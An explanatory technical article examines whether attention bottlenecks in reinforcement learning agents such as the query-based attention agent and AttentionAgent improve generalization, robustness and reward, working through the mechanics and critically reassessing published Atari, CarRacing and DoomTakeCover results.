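# How attention bottlenecks affect the generalization, robustness and reward of reinforcement learning agents

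## What is an attention bottleneck, and how is its effect on behaviour tested?

An attention bottleneck is a part of an agent's neural network that passes only a selected or weighted fraction of each image to the part that chooses actions. Researchers were building such bottlenecks into Atari-playing agents by 2015, partly so that a person could see which region of the image the agent was acting on. Some also reported that their agents kept working after changes of colour or background that made agents with access to the whole image fail. This claim about behaviour has to be tested separately, and the results depend heavily on how researchers set up the test.

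### Agents, rewards and training runs

Reinforcement learning agents learn by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. An experiment connects two programs, the agent and its environment, which might be a driving game. At every time step, the agent receives an image from the environment and responds with an action, such as steering left. The environment then produces the next image and a reward. The agent's policy is the rule for choosing an action based on what the agent has observed, usually by giving each available action a probability. An episode runs from a starting position until, for example, the player dies or time runs out. The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode, and is generally what papers mean by a score.

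The policy here is a neural network, which computes its output through many steps of simple arithmetic using thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Agents that work from images mostly use a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture. Each filter responds to a local pattern, such as an edge or a patch of colour, and together they produce a coarse grid of features. *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (Tang, Nguyen and Ha, 2020) describes the usual design, in which the whole grid goes to the layers that compute the action. This design gives no part of the image priority in advance, so only training can adjust the weights to favour the parts that matter. An agent like this, with no attention bottleneck, is an unconstrained convolutional agent.

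A training run begins with random weights. The agent plays, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the return tends to rise, and the run stops after a fixed number of time steps. Each run produces one trained agent. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) compare such an agent to a single rat in a maze, and the algorithm with all its settings to the rat's subspecies.

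### Soft and hard attention

An attention bottleneck limits how much of an agent's input reaches the policy, which chooses the agent's actions. A selection step examines the whole input and decides what passes, like an operator who watches twenty camera feeds and controls what appears on a guard's single screen. In soft attention, the selection step weights all parts of the input and blends them, as if the operator overlaid all twenty feeds with one or two clear and the rest faint. In hard attention, it passes some parts and removes the rest, as if the operator showed two feeds and cut the other eighteen. Because the selection step still examines everything in both cases, an irrelevant change in the input can affect the policy by changing what is selected.

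*Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network* (Sorokin, Seleznev and colleagues, 2015) describes an early Atari agent with soft and hard versions of attention. Both versions divide the game screen into a 7 by 7 grid and describe each location by a list of 256 features. The soft version gives each of the 49 locations a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes the weighted sum to the policy, which therefore receives one list of 256 numbers instead of 49. The hard version draws one location at random, using the weights as probabilities, and passes on only that location's list.

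The choice between soft and hard attention also affects training. A small change in a soft weight changes the output slightly, so the standard training method, which follows the gradient (the direction in which each weight should move to improve the result), works with a soft bottleneck. A hard choice jumps from one location to another, so there is no gradient to follow. *Learning to predict where to look in interactive environments* (2016), which added soft attention to an Atari agent, uses this difference to distinguish the two families. To train hard attention, Sorokin and colleagues estimated a gradient from the rewards that followed each random choice. Tang and colleagues instead used an evolutionary search, which needs no gradient because it tries many variants of the weights and moves towards those that score best.

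### From psychology to Atari

Psychologists had argued over a similar pair of options for human attention. Donald Broadbent proposed a filter that blocks whatever a person is not attending to, and Anne Treisman revised his model so that the filter only weakens the unattended signal. Evidence that people lose unattended information came from inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view while busy with something else. In an early demonstration by Neisser and Becklen, 79% of participants who were counting basketball passes missed a woman with an umbrella walking across the screen, according to *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation*. In a later version, about half the viewers missed a person in a gorilla suit.

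Tang and Ha (2020), in *Using Selective Attention in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, took inattentional blindness as their model and suggested that a similar restriction might help a machine. But people seem to retain a good deal of information about things they don't notice. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, ran five experiments with about 25,000 participants and questioned those who denied having noticed anything. In the first experiment, 63.6% of these people could still say which side of the display an unexpected line had appeared on, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Human inattention therefore seems closer to weakening the input than to cutting it off. This means it lends less support to complete blocking than the gorilla experiment suggests, though it is not an argument against building agents with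 hard attention.

Two later agents did most to establish the idea. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) trained a soft-attention agent, the query-based attention agent, on 57 Atari games. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, generates the queries that determine its attention weights. Tang and colleagues' AttentionAgent uses hard attention. It keeps ten small patches of the image and acts on their positions alone.

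### Two claims

The first claimed benefit of these designs is that they show what information the agent uses. An attention map displays the bottleneck's own weights or selections, whereas researchers compute a saliency map from outside after training, for instance by blurring one spot of the image at a time and measuring how much the output changes. Mott and colleagues argue that an attention map is more direct because the policy's information about the image has to pass through the weights the map displays.

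The second claim is that the agent behaves better. Tang and Ha attribute their agent's success in altered environments to its ability to "not see details" that could confuse it.

The claim that attention shows what an agent uses doesn't imply the claim that attention helps it generalize, or vice versa. An agent could display exactly what it uses and still drive off the road when the grass turns blue. It could also stay on the road for a reason unrelated to attention, such as having very few weights. Yet the two claims have appeared together from the start, when Sorokin and colleagues made both in 2015. Their evidence for "greater generalization ability" was that their agent outscored an older one in some of the five games it had trained on. Higher scores in familiar games are weak evidence of performance in unfamiliar ones.

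### The test environments

*Atari.* The Arcade Learning Environment provides dozens of Atari 2600 games in which the agent receives the screen as input and chooses joystick moves. Point scales differ between games, so researchers convert points into a human-normalised score: 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random), where "random" is the score from random play and "human" is the score of a human reference player. If random play earns 100 points and the human earns 1,100, an agent with 600 points has a normalised score of 50%.

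Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) warn in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that averages of these percentages can mislead. A few games can dominate the mean. Across 57 games, a single score of 5,700% adds 100 percentage points to the mean, and the query-based attention agent scores above 5,700% in several games. The median, by contrast, can hide failure on nearly half the games, since an agent that scores 0% on 28 games and 100% on the other 29 has a median of 100%.

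In *CarRacing*, the agent steers, accelerates and brakes a car on a randomly generated track seen from above. It loses 0.1 points per time step and earns 1,000 points in total for visiting every tile of the track, so an agent that covers the whole track in 800 steps scores 920. The task counts as solved when the agent averages above 900 over 100 episodes.

In *DoomTakeCover*, which takes place in a room from the shooter game Doom, the agent moves left, moves right or stands still to dodge fireballs. It earns one point per step survived, up to 2,100, and the task counts as solved at an average score of 750.

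Procgen is a suite of games from OpenAI, each with a practically endless supply of computer-generated levels. The standard procedure is to train agents on 200 fixed levels and test them on the full range.

DeepMind Control is a set of simulated physical control tasks, such as swinging a pendulum upright, with returns between 0 and 1,000. The Distracting Control Suite varies visual features of these tasks, such as the colours of objects and the camera angle, and other variants play video in the background.

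Some tests change only distractors, which are visible but irrelevant to the task, such as blue grass or a video background. A new Procgen level also changes the layout, so the agent may need to take a different route as well as ignore the scenery. An agent that handles one kind of change may not handle the other.

### The zero-shot test and a fair comparison

In a zero-shot test, researchers put a trained agent into a changed environment and record its score without further training. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) stress in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that zero-shot testing also rules out using any data from the test environment. They point out that work on Atari has mostly tested policies in the same environment they were trained in.

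The result should include the agent's scores in both the original environment and the changed one. The drop between them is informative, but on its own it can make a bad agent look robust. Kirk and colleagues note that a system performing at chance in both environments shows no drop. The result also depends on which changes are tested. Tang and colleagues altered only what was irrelevant to the task, and they acknowledge that their modifications "are catered to attention-based methods".

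Suppose an agent with a bottleneck keeps its score when the grass changes colour, while an unconstrained convolutional agent loses half of its score. The bottleneck explains the difference only if the agents are otherwise nearly the same, but in the founding papers they differ considerably in other ways. Mott and colleagues compared their agent with two baselines that had no bottleneck and a deeper convolutional encoder (the front end that turns the image into features). On seven games, they also compared it with two variants that differed only in how the attention weights are computed. Both variants also have a bottleneck, so this comparison isolates the value of the queries but does not test the value of the bottleneck.

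The gap is wider for AttentionAgent. It has 3,667 trainable weights and was trained by evolution, while one of the agents it is compared with has 445,955 and was trained with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a gradient-based algorithm. If AttentionAgent holds up better, the cause might be the bottleneck, the evolutionary search, the agent's small size, or the fact that its controller receives positions but no colours. A fair test would give both agents the same encoder and training method, and add the bottleneck to only one of them.

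It would also give them the same training budget, measured in time steps. Patterson and colleagues explain that counting episodes instead is misleading. One agent might spend 9,999 steps exploring in its first episode while another reaches the goal in 100, and the first would then seem to learn very fast from its second episode on. The amount of training is easy to overlook when agents are trained by evolution. In CarRacing, each round of AttentionAgent's search evaluated 256 candidates over 16 episodes each, so every update to the weights took 4,096 episodes.

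Finally, a fair test trains several agents of each kind. Two runs of one algorithm start with different random weights, which then lead to different experiences. Patterson and colleagues compare these two sources of variation to nature and nurture. Their effect on results is large. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) recalls an experiment that split ten runs of one algorithm, all with identical settings, into two groups of five. The two groups' learning curves seemed to come from different distributions. Agarwal and colleagues found that researchers normally use 3 to 10 runs, but estimated that a trustworthy median requires 50 to 100 on a benchmark of 26 Atari games with short training. Few groups can do that many, since even five runs on each of 50 games, at the standard training length, take more than 1,000 days on a graphics processor.

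### Spread over episodes and spread over runs

Papers often report scores with a "±", which can mean different things. Tang and colleagues report a score of 914 ± 15 for AttentionAgent in CarRacing, where 15 is the standard deviation over 100 consecutive test episodes. It measures how much a trained agent's score varies between tracks, not how much the results would vary between training runs.

Let R be the variance between trained agents and E the variance between episodes of the same agent. The average over m episodes of one agent then has variance R + E/m. More episodes shrink E/m towards zero but do not change R. Only more training runs reduce R's contribution to the variance of the average, which becomes (R + E/m)/n with n agents.

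Scores can vary more between agents or more between one agent's games. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained ten agents per algorithm on each of five Atari games and had each agent play 100 times. In one case, all ten agents had a similarly wide spread of scores, so the variation was within each agent. In Space Invaders, the ten agents' combined scores formed two separate peaks, which tests of a single agent could have missed. A wide "±" is not necessarily a sign of unreliable training. AttentionAgent scored 1125 ± 589 in DoomTakeCover, and Tang and colleagues attribute the spread to the game, where fireballs can approach from outside the agent's view.

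Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) show how bad R can get in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 100 agents on each of 59 control tasks, and on the pendulum task 30% of the PPO runs failed outright. A researcher who trained only one such agent would have a 70% chance of missing the failures, however many episodes they tested it on. The chance is still about one in three with three agents and about one in six with five.

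## How does a bottleneck limit what the policy can use, and when should that make it robust?

More training runs make a measured difference between two agents more trustworthy, but they don't explain it. To predict when a bottleneck should protect an agent from irrelevant changes in the image, we have to trace how such a change affects the agent's computation from the pixels to the action. The query-based attention agent and AttentionAgent compute their actions differently, so an irrelevant change can reach the policy by different routes in each.

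### The query-based attention agent

At each time step, Mott and colleagues' agent receives an Atari frame of 210 by 160 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. Convolutional layers (two according to the paper's appendix, three according to its main text) reduce the frame to a coarse grid of features. A recurrent layer then combines this grid with a memory of earlier frames, stored separately for each location. The output is a 27 by 20 grid of 540 locations, each described by 128 numbers.

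The agent splits these 128 numbers into two parts. Eight form the location's key, which helps determine how much weight the location gets. The other 120 form its value, the content that the location can contribute to the policy's input. The agent appends the same 64 numbers, called the spatial basis, to both parts. They encode where the location is and never change. Each is the product of two waves, one running down the grid and one running across it, such as cos(πui/h) × cos(πvj/w) for row i and column j of a grid with h rows and w columns. The frequencies u and v differ from one number to the next, so the 64 numbers together identify a location.

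The policy's own recurrent network is of a standard type called an LSTM (long short-term memory). A small additional network turns the LSTM's state from the previous time step into four queries. A query is a list of 72 numbers, which match the 8 content numbers and 64 position numbers of a key. For each query q, the agent does three calculations:

- It multiplies q with each location's key entry by entry and adds up the products. This gives the location a score, or logit, eᵢ.
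- It turns the 540 logits into weights with a softmax, Aᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ). The weights are all positive and add up to 1.
- It computes the weighted sum of the values, a = Σ Aᵢvᵢ, which Mott and colleagues call the answer.

The policy receives four answers, along with the queries, the previous action and the previous reward. The answers contain 4 × 120 = 480 numbers about content, compared with 64,800 in the full grid of values. Summing over locations also discards their arrangement, since shuffling them would give the same total. Without the spatial basis, the policy would have almost no way to tell where anything was.

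Mott and colleagues distinguish "what" queries from "where" queries. In a "what" query, the position entries are zero, so the weights depend only on content. They might concentrate on anything that resembles an enemy, and the position part of the answer then gives the enemy's location. In a "where" query, the content entries are zero, so the weights concentrate on a fixed place, and the content part of the answer describes what is there. Many queries mix the two.

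The two kinds of query are vulnerable to different distractors. A pure "where" query produces the same weights whatever the frame contains, so a distractor elsewhere on the screen can't change them, but the content of a distractor in the chosen place gets through. A "what" query can give little weight to a distractor anywhere on the screen, provided the distractor's key doesn't resemble the keys that match the query. A distractor can't affect either kind of query in the step when it first appears, because queries come from the previous state. It can affect them from the next step on if it has changed an answer.

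### AttentionAgent

The agent built by Tang and colleagues shrinks each frame to 96 by 96 pixels, then cuts it into overlapping patches of 7 by 7 pixels, with a new patch starting every 4 pixels across and down. This gives 23 × 23 = 529 patches, each with 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 colour values.

Two small sets of trained weights turn each patch into a key of four numbers and a query of four numbers. With the keys stacked in a matrix K and the queries in a matrix Q, the agent computes

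A = softmax(KQᵀ / √147),

where 147 is the size of a patch (d_in in the paper) and the softmax applies to each row separately. The result is a table of 529 by 529 weights in which every row adds up to 1. Tang and colleagues describe a row as one patch dividing a single vote among all 529 patches, itself included. The sum of a column is then the total vote for one patch, which they call its importance. There are 529 votes in all, so the average importance is 1.

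The agent ranks the patches by importance, which it computes from their contents but not their positions. It keeps the top ten and passes only the row and column of each patch's centre, rescaled to between 0 and 1, to the controller, an LSTM with 16 units that computes the action. These 20 numbers are the controller's entire visual input, so it does not receive the patches' contents.

Tang and colleagues say the agent can drive on coordinates alone because the selection step and the controller are trained together as one system. When they sampled patches by importance, the highest-ranked ones in CarRacing contained the red and white markers at the turns, and those in DoomTakeCover contained fire. Patches with almost no importance were mostly featureless. If the selection step reliably picks turn markers, the controller can locate a turn from a pair of coordinates.

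Tang and colleagues trained AttentionAgent with CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), an evolutionary search that draws candidate sets of weights from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution after each round. It stores the shape as a table with an entry for every pair of weights. The table has about 13 million entries for AttentionAgent's 3,667 weights, and would have about 200 billion for the 445,955 weights of the PPO agent in the same comparison. CMA-ES is therefore practical only for small networks, which makes it hard to separate the effect of evolutionary training from the effect of network size.

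### When hard attention guarantees the same action

AttentionAgent's actions depend only on the list of ten positions and the controller's memory. If an irrelevant change to the image leaves that list the same at every step of the episode, the actions stay the same too. An unconstrained convolutional agent has no such guarantee, because any change in the pixels can alter its features.

But the selection step still processes every patch, and a single different selection alters the controller's memory, which ends the guarantee for the rest of the episode. The order of the ten patches also matters. They are listed from most to least important, so if the third and fourth patches swap ranks, their coordinates swap places in the controller's input.

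A change in one unselected patch can affect the ranking of patches that haven't changed. When patch j changes, its own attention weights change, and the weights other patches give it may change too. If patch i's weight for j goes from Aᵢⱼ to A′ᵢⱼ, all the other weights in row i are multiplied by (1 − A′ᵢⱼ)/(1 − Aᵢⱼ) to keep the row's total at 1. This factor differs from row to row, so two unchanged patches can lose different amounts of total weight and swap ranks.

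The stability of the selection depends on the gap in importance, g, between the tenth and eleventh patches. If every patch's importance changes by less than g/2, the same ten patches stay selected, because even if the tenth falls and the eleventh rises, they can't meet. For example, if the tenth patch has 12 votes and the eleventh has 8, the selection survives any change that moves every total by less than 2 votes. The order of the ten patches also stays the same if every change is less than half the smallest gap between neighbours in the top ten.

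Nothing in the architecture makes this margin immune to colour. Suppose the whole image becomes brighter, with the same amount added to every colour value. Each key then shifts by the same list of numbers u, and each query by the same list w. Before division by √147, the logit between patches i and j changes from kᵢ·qⱼ to

(kᵢ + u)·(qⱼ + w) = kᵢ·qⱼ + kᵢ·w + u·qⱼ + u·w.

Two of the new terms, kᵢ·w and u·w, are the same for every patch j in a row, so the softmax cancels them. The remaining term, u·qⱼ, raises the scores of some patches and lowers others according to their content, even though the brightness changed by the same amount across the whole image. Training in one colour scheme does not directly reward the agent for keeping this term small. Tang and colleagues found that the distribution of importance was consistent over 20 test episodes, but they ran these episodes in the original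 environments, so the result doesn't show how much of the margin would remain after a change of colour.

### Leakage and displaced attention

Soft attention offers no such all-or-nothing guarantee. Every location has a weight above zero, so a change anywhere in the image can alter the answer a little. We can work out how much by comparing the answer before the change, Σ Aᵢvᵢ, with the answer after it, Σ A′ᵢv′ᵢ. Subtracting the first from the second, and both adding and subtracting Σ A′ᵢvᵢ, gives

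a′ − a = Σ A′ᵢ(v′ᵢ − vᵢ) + Σ (A′ᵢ − Aᵢ)vᵢ.

The first sum is leakage, in which changed content at some locations affects the answer in proportion to their weights. The second is displaced attention, in which the weights have shifted, so the answer contains more of some locations and less of others even where the content is unchanged.

A bottleneck should make the policy robust to a distractor when leakage and displaced attention are both small for all four queries. Leakage is small if the changed locations have little total weight. Displaced attention is small if the weights barely move, or if they move only between locations with similar values. A low weight on the distractor's location before it appears doesn't guarantee robustness, because the distractor may produce a high logit there.

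The split isn't unique. We could instead multiply the change in content by the old weights and the change in weights by the new values, which would shift some of the effect from leakage to displacement without changing the total. We use the new weights for leakage so that a distractor counts according to the attention it actually receives.

### An example with 540 locations

Suppose a single query of the query-based attention agent gives a logit of 6 to one relevant location in the grid, such as one that contains an enemy, and a logit of 0 to each of the other 539. Since exp(6) is about 403 and exp(0) is 1, the relevant location gets a weight of 403/(403 + 539) = 0.43. Each of the others gets only about 0.001, but together they get 0.57, more than half of the total.

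Now a distractor with a logit of 7 appears at one of these other locations. Since exp(7) is about 1,097, the new total is 403 + 1,097 + 538 = 2,038. The relevant location's weight falls to 0.20 and the distractor gets a weight of 0.54, although the enemy has not changed.

Suppose one of the numbers in the values is 1 at the enemy's location and 0 everywhere else.

| Change to the image | Leakage | Displaced attention | Answer (0.43 before) |
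|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor with logit 7 and value 0 | 0 | −0.23 | 0.20 |
| Distractor with logit 7 and value −1 | −0.54 | −0.23 | −0.34 |
| Distractor with logit 0 and value −1 | −0.001 | 0 | 0.43 |
| New background: all 539 other values rise to 0.5, logits stay at 0 | +0.29 | 0 | 0.71 |

Soft attention works as intended in the third row, where the distractor's key doesn't match the query and its effect is negligible. The last row shows why this protection doesn't extend to a new background, even one that attracts no extra attention. Tiny weights on hundreds of locations add up, and the answer rises by about two thirds. Distractors can also draw weight away from the relevant location without having unusually high logits. If ten of the other locations acquired logits of 6, perhaps because they contained objects resembling the enemy, the relevant location's weight would drop to 0.08.

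A larger gap between the logits would reduce leakage from the background. *Sessa* (2026), a paper on sequence models, proves that one of n items gets a weight of at least 1 − δ whenever its logit exceeds all others by log((n − 1)/δ). With 540 locations, a lead of about 10.9 is therefore enough to give one location 99% of the weight.

Some trained networks have smaller gaps than this. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) gave two of Google's Gemma language models about 4,000 tokens of code and measured the difference between the largest and smallest logit for one query in each attention head. The difference averaged 5.69 in one model and 5.82 in the other, but reached 14.78 and 32.74 in individual heads. A logit of 6 is therefore plausible, at least for language models, though an Atari agent could well learn sharper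 weights.

Some evidence suggests that the query-based attention agent made little use of low-weight locations in familiar frames. Mott and colleagues report that weights outside the attended areas were very close to zero, though some heads were sharply peaked and others more diffuse. They also reran trained agents after setting every weight below a tenth of the largest one to zero and rescaling the rest. Over 15 runs per setting, the agents kept 88% ± 11% of their score in Breakout, 89% ± 13% in Ms. Pacman, 116% ± 29% in Seaquest and 98% ± 12% in Space Invaders. The uncertainties are large enough that the agents could still have lost 10% or 20% of their score in some games.

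In the example, this cut-off would remove all leakage from the background and raise the enemy's weight from 0.43 to 1. It would do little about displacement, because the distractor with a logit of 7 would also pass the cut-off and get a weight of 0.73, leaving the enemy with 0.27. The "semi-hard" attention in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps only the k highest-weighted objects but still weights them softly so that training can use gradients. It likewise limits the influence of irrelevant objects outside the top k, but a distractor can still rank among the top k.

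*DRIFT* (2026) measured how far attention weights can move in π0, a model that controls robots using camera images and written instructions. It added an adversarial patch covering 3.5% of the 256 regions into which the model divides a camera view, and measured how much of the attention from the word "bowl", the object to be grasped, went to that area. The share was 1.7% without the patch and 28–33% with it over the first three steps of a failed attempt. The patch was designed to make the robot fail, so an ordinary distractor would probably shift attention less. π0 also has no attention bottleneck, so a shift in these weights may not have the same effect on its actions as it would in the query-based attention agent.

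### How unattended regions can still reach the policy

In the query-based attention agent, the value at each location contains information from other parts of the image as well as from that location. With the filter sizes in the appendix of Mott and colleagues, neighbouring locations are 8 pixels apart, but the features at each one depend on a 36 by 36 pixel square of the current frame. The recurrent layer extends this further, because its filters can carry information from each location to its neighbours at every step. After 26 steps, something at the top of the screen could have influenced the values at the bottom. The agent repeats each action for four frames, so this takes less than two seconds of play.

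A distractor can therefore change the content of an attended location without receiving any attention itself. In the formula, this is leakage at a location with a high attention weight. If a distractor next to the enemy shifted the enemy's value from 1 to 0.5, the answer in the example would fall by 0.21 with no change in the attention map. The architecture makes this possible, but whether a trained agent mixes in this much outside information depends on its learned parameters.

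One way to prevent this mixing is to select patches before encoding them. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes bottlenecks on raw patches from attention inside the network. AttentionAgent uses the first design, so each patch contains only its own pixels. Tang and colleagues note that the agent could also run convolutional layers around each selected patch and pass on the resulting features. That would give the controller more information, but large filters would again mix in pixels from outside the patch.

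Even the positions of raw patches carry information about the rest of the image. Tang and Ha trained a version of AttentionAgent in CarRacing with random noise in place of the grass. It selected only patches of noise, never the road, but still got around the track. It seems to have estimated where the lane was from the number of selected patches on the left and right of the screen. The road still affected the agent's actions, because no patches were selected there. A viewer who assumed that only the selected patches mattered would have wrongly concluded that the agent was ignoring the road.

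### Other explanations for AttentionAgent's tolerance of colour changes

If AttentionAgent keeps driving after the grass changes colour, spatial selection may be the reason, but the most direct alternative is that the controller receives no colours. As long as the same ten patches stay selected, their contents could change completely without affecting the action. This restricts the kind of information that passes, not the part of the image it comes from. Tang and colleagues mention giving the controller a histogram of each selected patch's colours, which would help separate the two explanations. If an agent built this way lost its tolerance while still selecting the right patches, the missing colours would explain the original agent's tolerance.

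Small network size is another possible explanation for robustness, since it leaves less room to learn incidental details of the training images. In *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects*, Pinto and Tavares (2025) describe an agent that divides the image into regions of similar colour, selects one, and passes only the two coordinates of its centre to the controller. With 1,406 weights, it matched or beat a retrained AttentionAgent in CarRacing and DoomTakeCover. They didn't test it in altered environments, so their result shows that a tiny network can perform these tasks well, but not that its size makes it robust. Separating the effect of size from that of the bottleneck would require testing an equally small network with no attention bottleneck.

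Evolutionary training might also help. CMA-ES moves towards regions where many slightly different sets of weights score well, which could favour policies that tolerate small disturbances in general. But not every evolutionary method is enough on its own. One of the agents Tang and colleagues used for comparison was trained with a genetic algorithm, and it lost about half its score when the colours in CarRacing changed. That agent had over 4.7 million weights, so evolution might help only when the network is small.

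In a follow-up experiment, *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer* (2021) replaced AttentionAgent's selection step with a different attention layer but kept its policy network and CMA-ES settings. The new agent still coped with unfamiliar backgrounds, though the car jittered from side to side. This makes it less likely that voting for ten patches is essential. The experiment can't show whether some form of attention is essential, because the new agent had both attention and evolutionary training.

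In DoomTakeCover, the agent may not depend much on what is on the screen. The single-region agent built by Pinto and Tavares ignored the fireballs. It tracked the rightmost monster and moved left and right in a steady rhythm, which works because monsters aim at the player's current position. Since AttentionAgent scored about the same, Pinto and Tavares suspect that its controller may also rely mainly on periodic movement, even though its selected patches include fireballs. An agent that moves from side to side whatever is on the screen would still dodge fireballs if the floor texture changed. But Tang and colleagues observed that AttentionAgent detects the wall near a corner of the room and changes its dodging strategy, so it probably makes some use of the image. One test would be to replace the fireballs' coordinates with ones recorded in another episode. If the score held up, the agent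 wasn't using them to dodge.

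## Does a bottleneck cost reward in the training environment?

A bottleneck should lower an agent's score even in its training environment if it discards something the agent needs, but if it discards only irrelevant details, the score could stay the same, or even rise because the policy has less to sort through. In 2019, Mott and colleagues trained the query-based attention agent separately on each of 57 Atari games and compared it with two agents that had no bottleneck. The feedforward baseline goes straight from image features to an action, and the LSTM baseline adds a memory to the same network.

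### The Atari averages and what they hide

The attention agent had a median human-normalised score of 407.1%, compared with 284.5% for the feedforward baseline and 45.0% for the LSTM baseline. The means were 1649.0%, 1479.5% and 1222.0%, respectively. These averages seem to leave out one game with a score near zero, because the per-game scores of the attention agent and the feedforward baseline match the reported means only when their sums are divided by 56. Over all 57 games, the attention agent still scores higher than the feedforward baseline, with a median of 401.1% compared with 275.0% and a mean of 1620.1% compared with 1453.5%.

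The attention agent's lead over the feedforward baseline disappears when the two are compared game by game. The attention agent scored higher on 26 games, lower on 26 and the same on 5. It scored at least twice as much as the baseline on nine games and less than half as much on ten. The table lists every game on which only one of the two agents beat the human reference player.

| Game | Attention | Feedforward | LSTM |
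|---|---|---|---|
| Berzerk | 1844.3% | 39.8% | 353.6% |
| Amidar | 1138.9% | 50.9% | 2.7% |
| Asteroids | 626.3% | 75.3% | 545.8% |
| Seaquest | 546.5% | 8.5% | 0.6% |
| River Raid | 93.4% | 118.6% | −3.3% |
| Ice Hockey | 64.1% | 241.0% | 302.2% |
| Chopper Command | 12.3% | 5885.2% | 8622.1% |
| Battle Zone | 2.1% | 151.9% | 216.2% |
| Tennis | 0.7% | 307.4% | 153.5% |
| Kangaroo | 0.6% | 178.9% | 174.1% |

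A few games determine the difference in means. The attention agent's total score across all games is 9,497 percentage points higher than the feedforward baseline's. It leads by a combined 9,357 points on Assault, Asterix and Time Pilot, and trails by 5,873 on Chopper Command. The medians are also a poor guide to individual games. The attention agent's median game is Wizard of Wor, where it scored 401.1% and the feedforward baseline scored 842.5%.

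Mott and colleagues also trained a single agent of each kind on all the games at once. Both did much worse than the agents trained on one game. The attention agent did slightly worse than the feedforward baseline, scoring higher in 22 games, lower in 34 and the same in one. Its median score was 26.4%, against 31.7% for the baseline. The largest gap was in Boxing, where the attention agent scored 32.5% and the baseline 677.1%. A bottleneck may hurt performance more when one network has to find the relevant objects in dozens of different games, but this experiment doesn't test that explanation.

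### Why the comparison doesn't isolate the bottleneck

The baselines have a deeper encoder, which should help them. The attention agent has one memory in its vision system and another in its policy, while the feedforward baseline has neither. Either difference could cause a gain or loss in reward that is unrelated to attention.

The LSTM baseline should be the closer match to the attention agent because both have a memory, but its training seems to have failed on many games. It scored below 10% on 20 games, and on 11 of those the feedforward baseline beat the human player. In Pong, the LSTM scored 2.0% and the feedforward baseline scored 118.1%. Adding a memory shouldn't make a network that can win at Pong unable to play it. The gap between the attention agent's median of 407.1% and the LSTM's 45.0% therefore probably reflects failed training more than any benefit of attention.

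The LSTM baseline beat the human player on Chopper Command, Battle Zone, Kangaroo, Tennis and Ice Hockey, where the attention agent had its worst results, so memory in the policy can't be what made these games hard. The remaining possible causes are the bottleneck, the shallower encoder and bad luck in training. Poor tuning is less likely to explain the Battle Zone result, because Mott and colleagues used that game and five others to choose their training settings.

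A score near zero can mean that an agent had bad luck and never found the reward during training, even though its network could have learned to play. In Freeway, all three kinds of agent scored 0.1% when trained on that game alone, but the feedforward agent trained on all games at once reached 75.9%.

Repeated training runs would help distinguish bad luck from a lasting weakness, but the preprint doesn't report how many runs each score is based on or how much those runs varied. Mott and colleagues still describe the agent's performance as "competitive with state-of-the-art models" in the abstract of the published version, which is fair for the averages but leaves out the collapses. Independent results are also scarce. The project page for a reimplementation of the agent, made for a 2019 reproducibility challenge, lists no scores.

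### Where the queries come from

The preprint contains a second set of scores for the same agent on seven games. Mott and colleagues trained the agent again alongside two variants to test whether it matters that the queries come from the policy's memory, a design they call top-down attention. One variant learns a fixed set of queries and uses them at every time step. The other has no queries and weights each location by the length of its key vector.

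| Game | Top-down, main experiment | Top-down, second experiment | Fixed queries | Key length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 1138.9% | 903.6% | 225.7% | 547.5% |
| Asteroids | 626.3% | 541.1% | 88.0% | 126.4% |
| Berzerk | 1844.3% | 1153.9% | 285.3% | 334.1% |
| Enduro | 275.0% | 274.7% | 274.8% | 274.5% |
| Ms. Pacman | 442.8% | 414.3% | 198.4% | 199.6% |
| Seaquest | 546.5% | 28.2% | 1435.9% | 49.4% |
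| Space Invaders | 3668.0% | 3512.8% | 1798.1% | 2395.2% |

The top-down agent had a median of 541.1% in this experiment, compared with 274.7% for fixed queries and 274.5% for key length. Mott and colleagues report significant drops on six of the seven games when they removed top-down attention, but their scores show drops on five, since all the agents score about the same in Enduro.

The exception is Seaquest, where both variants beat the top-down agent. Mott and colleagues suggest that enemies in Seaquest appear in such a regular pattern that the agent has little need for sequential decisions. That might explain why fixed queries work well, but it can't explain why the top-down agent scored 546.5% in one experiment and 28.2% in the other. That gap could come from chance differences between training runs, or from a difference in training length or settings. Whatever the cause, the attention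 agent's large gain over the feedforward baseline in Seaquest is weak evidence for the bottleneck.

The experiment also doesn't show why top-down queries are better. A reviewer of the paper by Mott and colleagues noted that, unlike fixed queries, top-down queries change over time and can reflect the overall state of the task. The reviewer proposed a variant with a separate learned attention mask for each time step, so that attention would change over time without responding to the state of the task.

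These results also provide little evidence about whether a bottleneck reduces reward, because all three agents have one and the seven games include none of those on which the top-down agent lost to the feedforward baseline. However, the variant with fixed queries outscored that baseline on Amidar (225.7% to 50.9%) and Berzerk (285.3% to 39.8%). Some of the top-down agent's advantage on these games may therefore come from a feature it shares with the variants, such as the memory in the vision system.

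### Can an agent switch its bottleneck off?

A second reviewer asked why the attention agent should ever do worse than an agent without a bottleneck, given that it could spread its attention evenly over the whole image. Mott and colleagues wrote in a reply published by NeurIPS that spreading attention evenly is like averaging over the entire output of the convolutional network, which blurs the information across the image.

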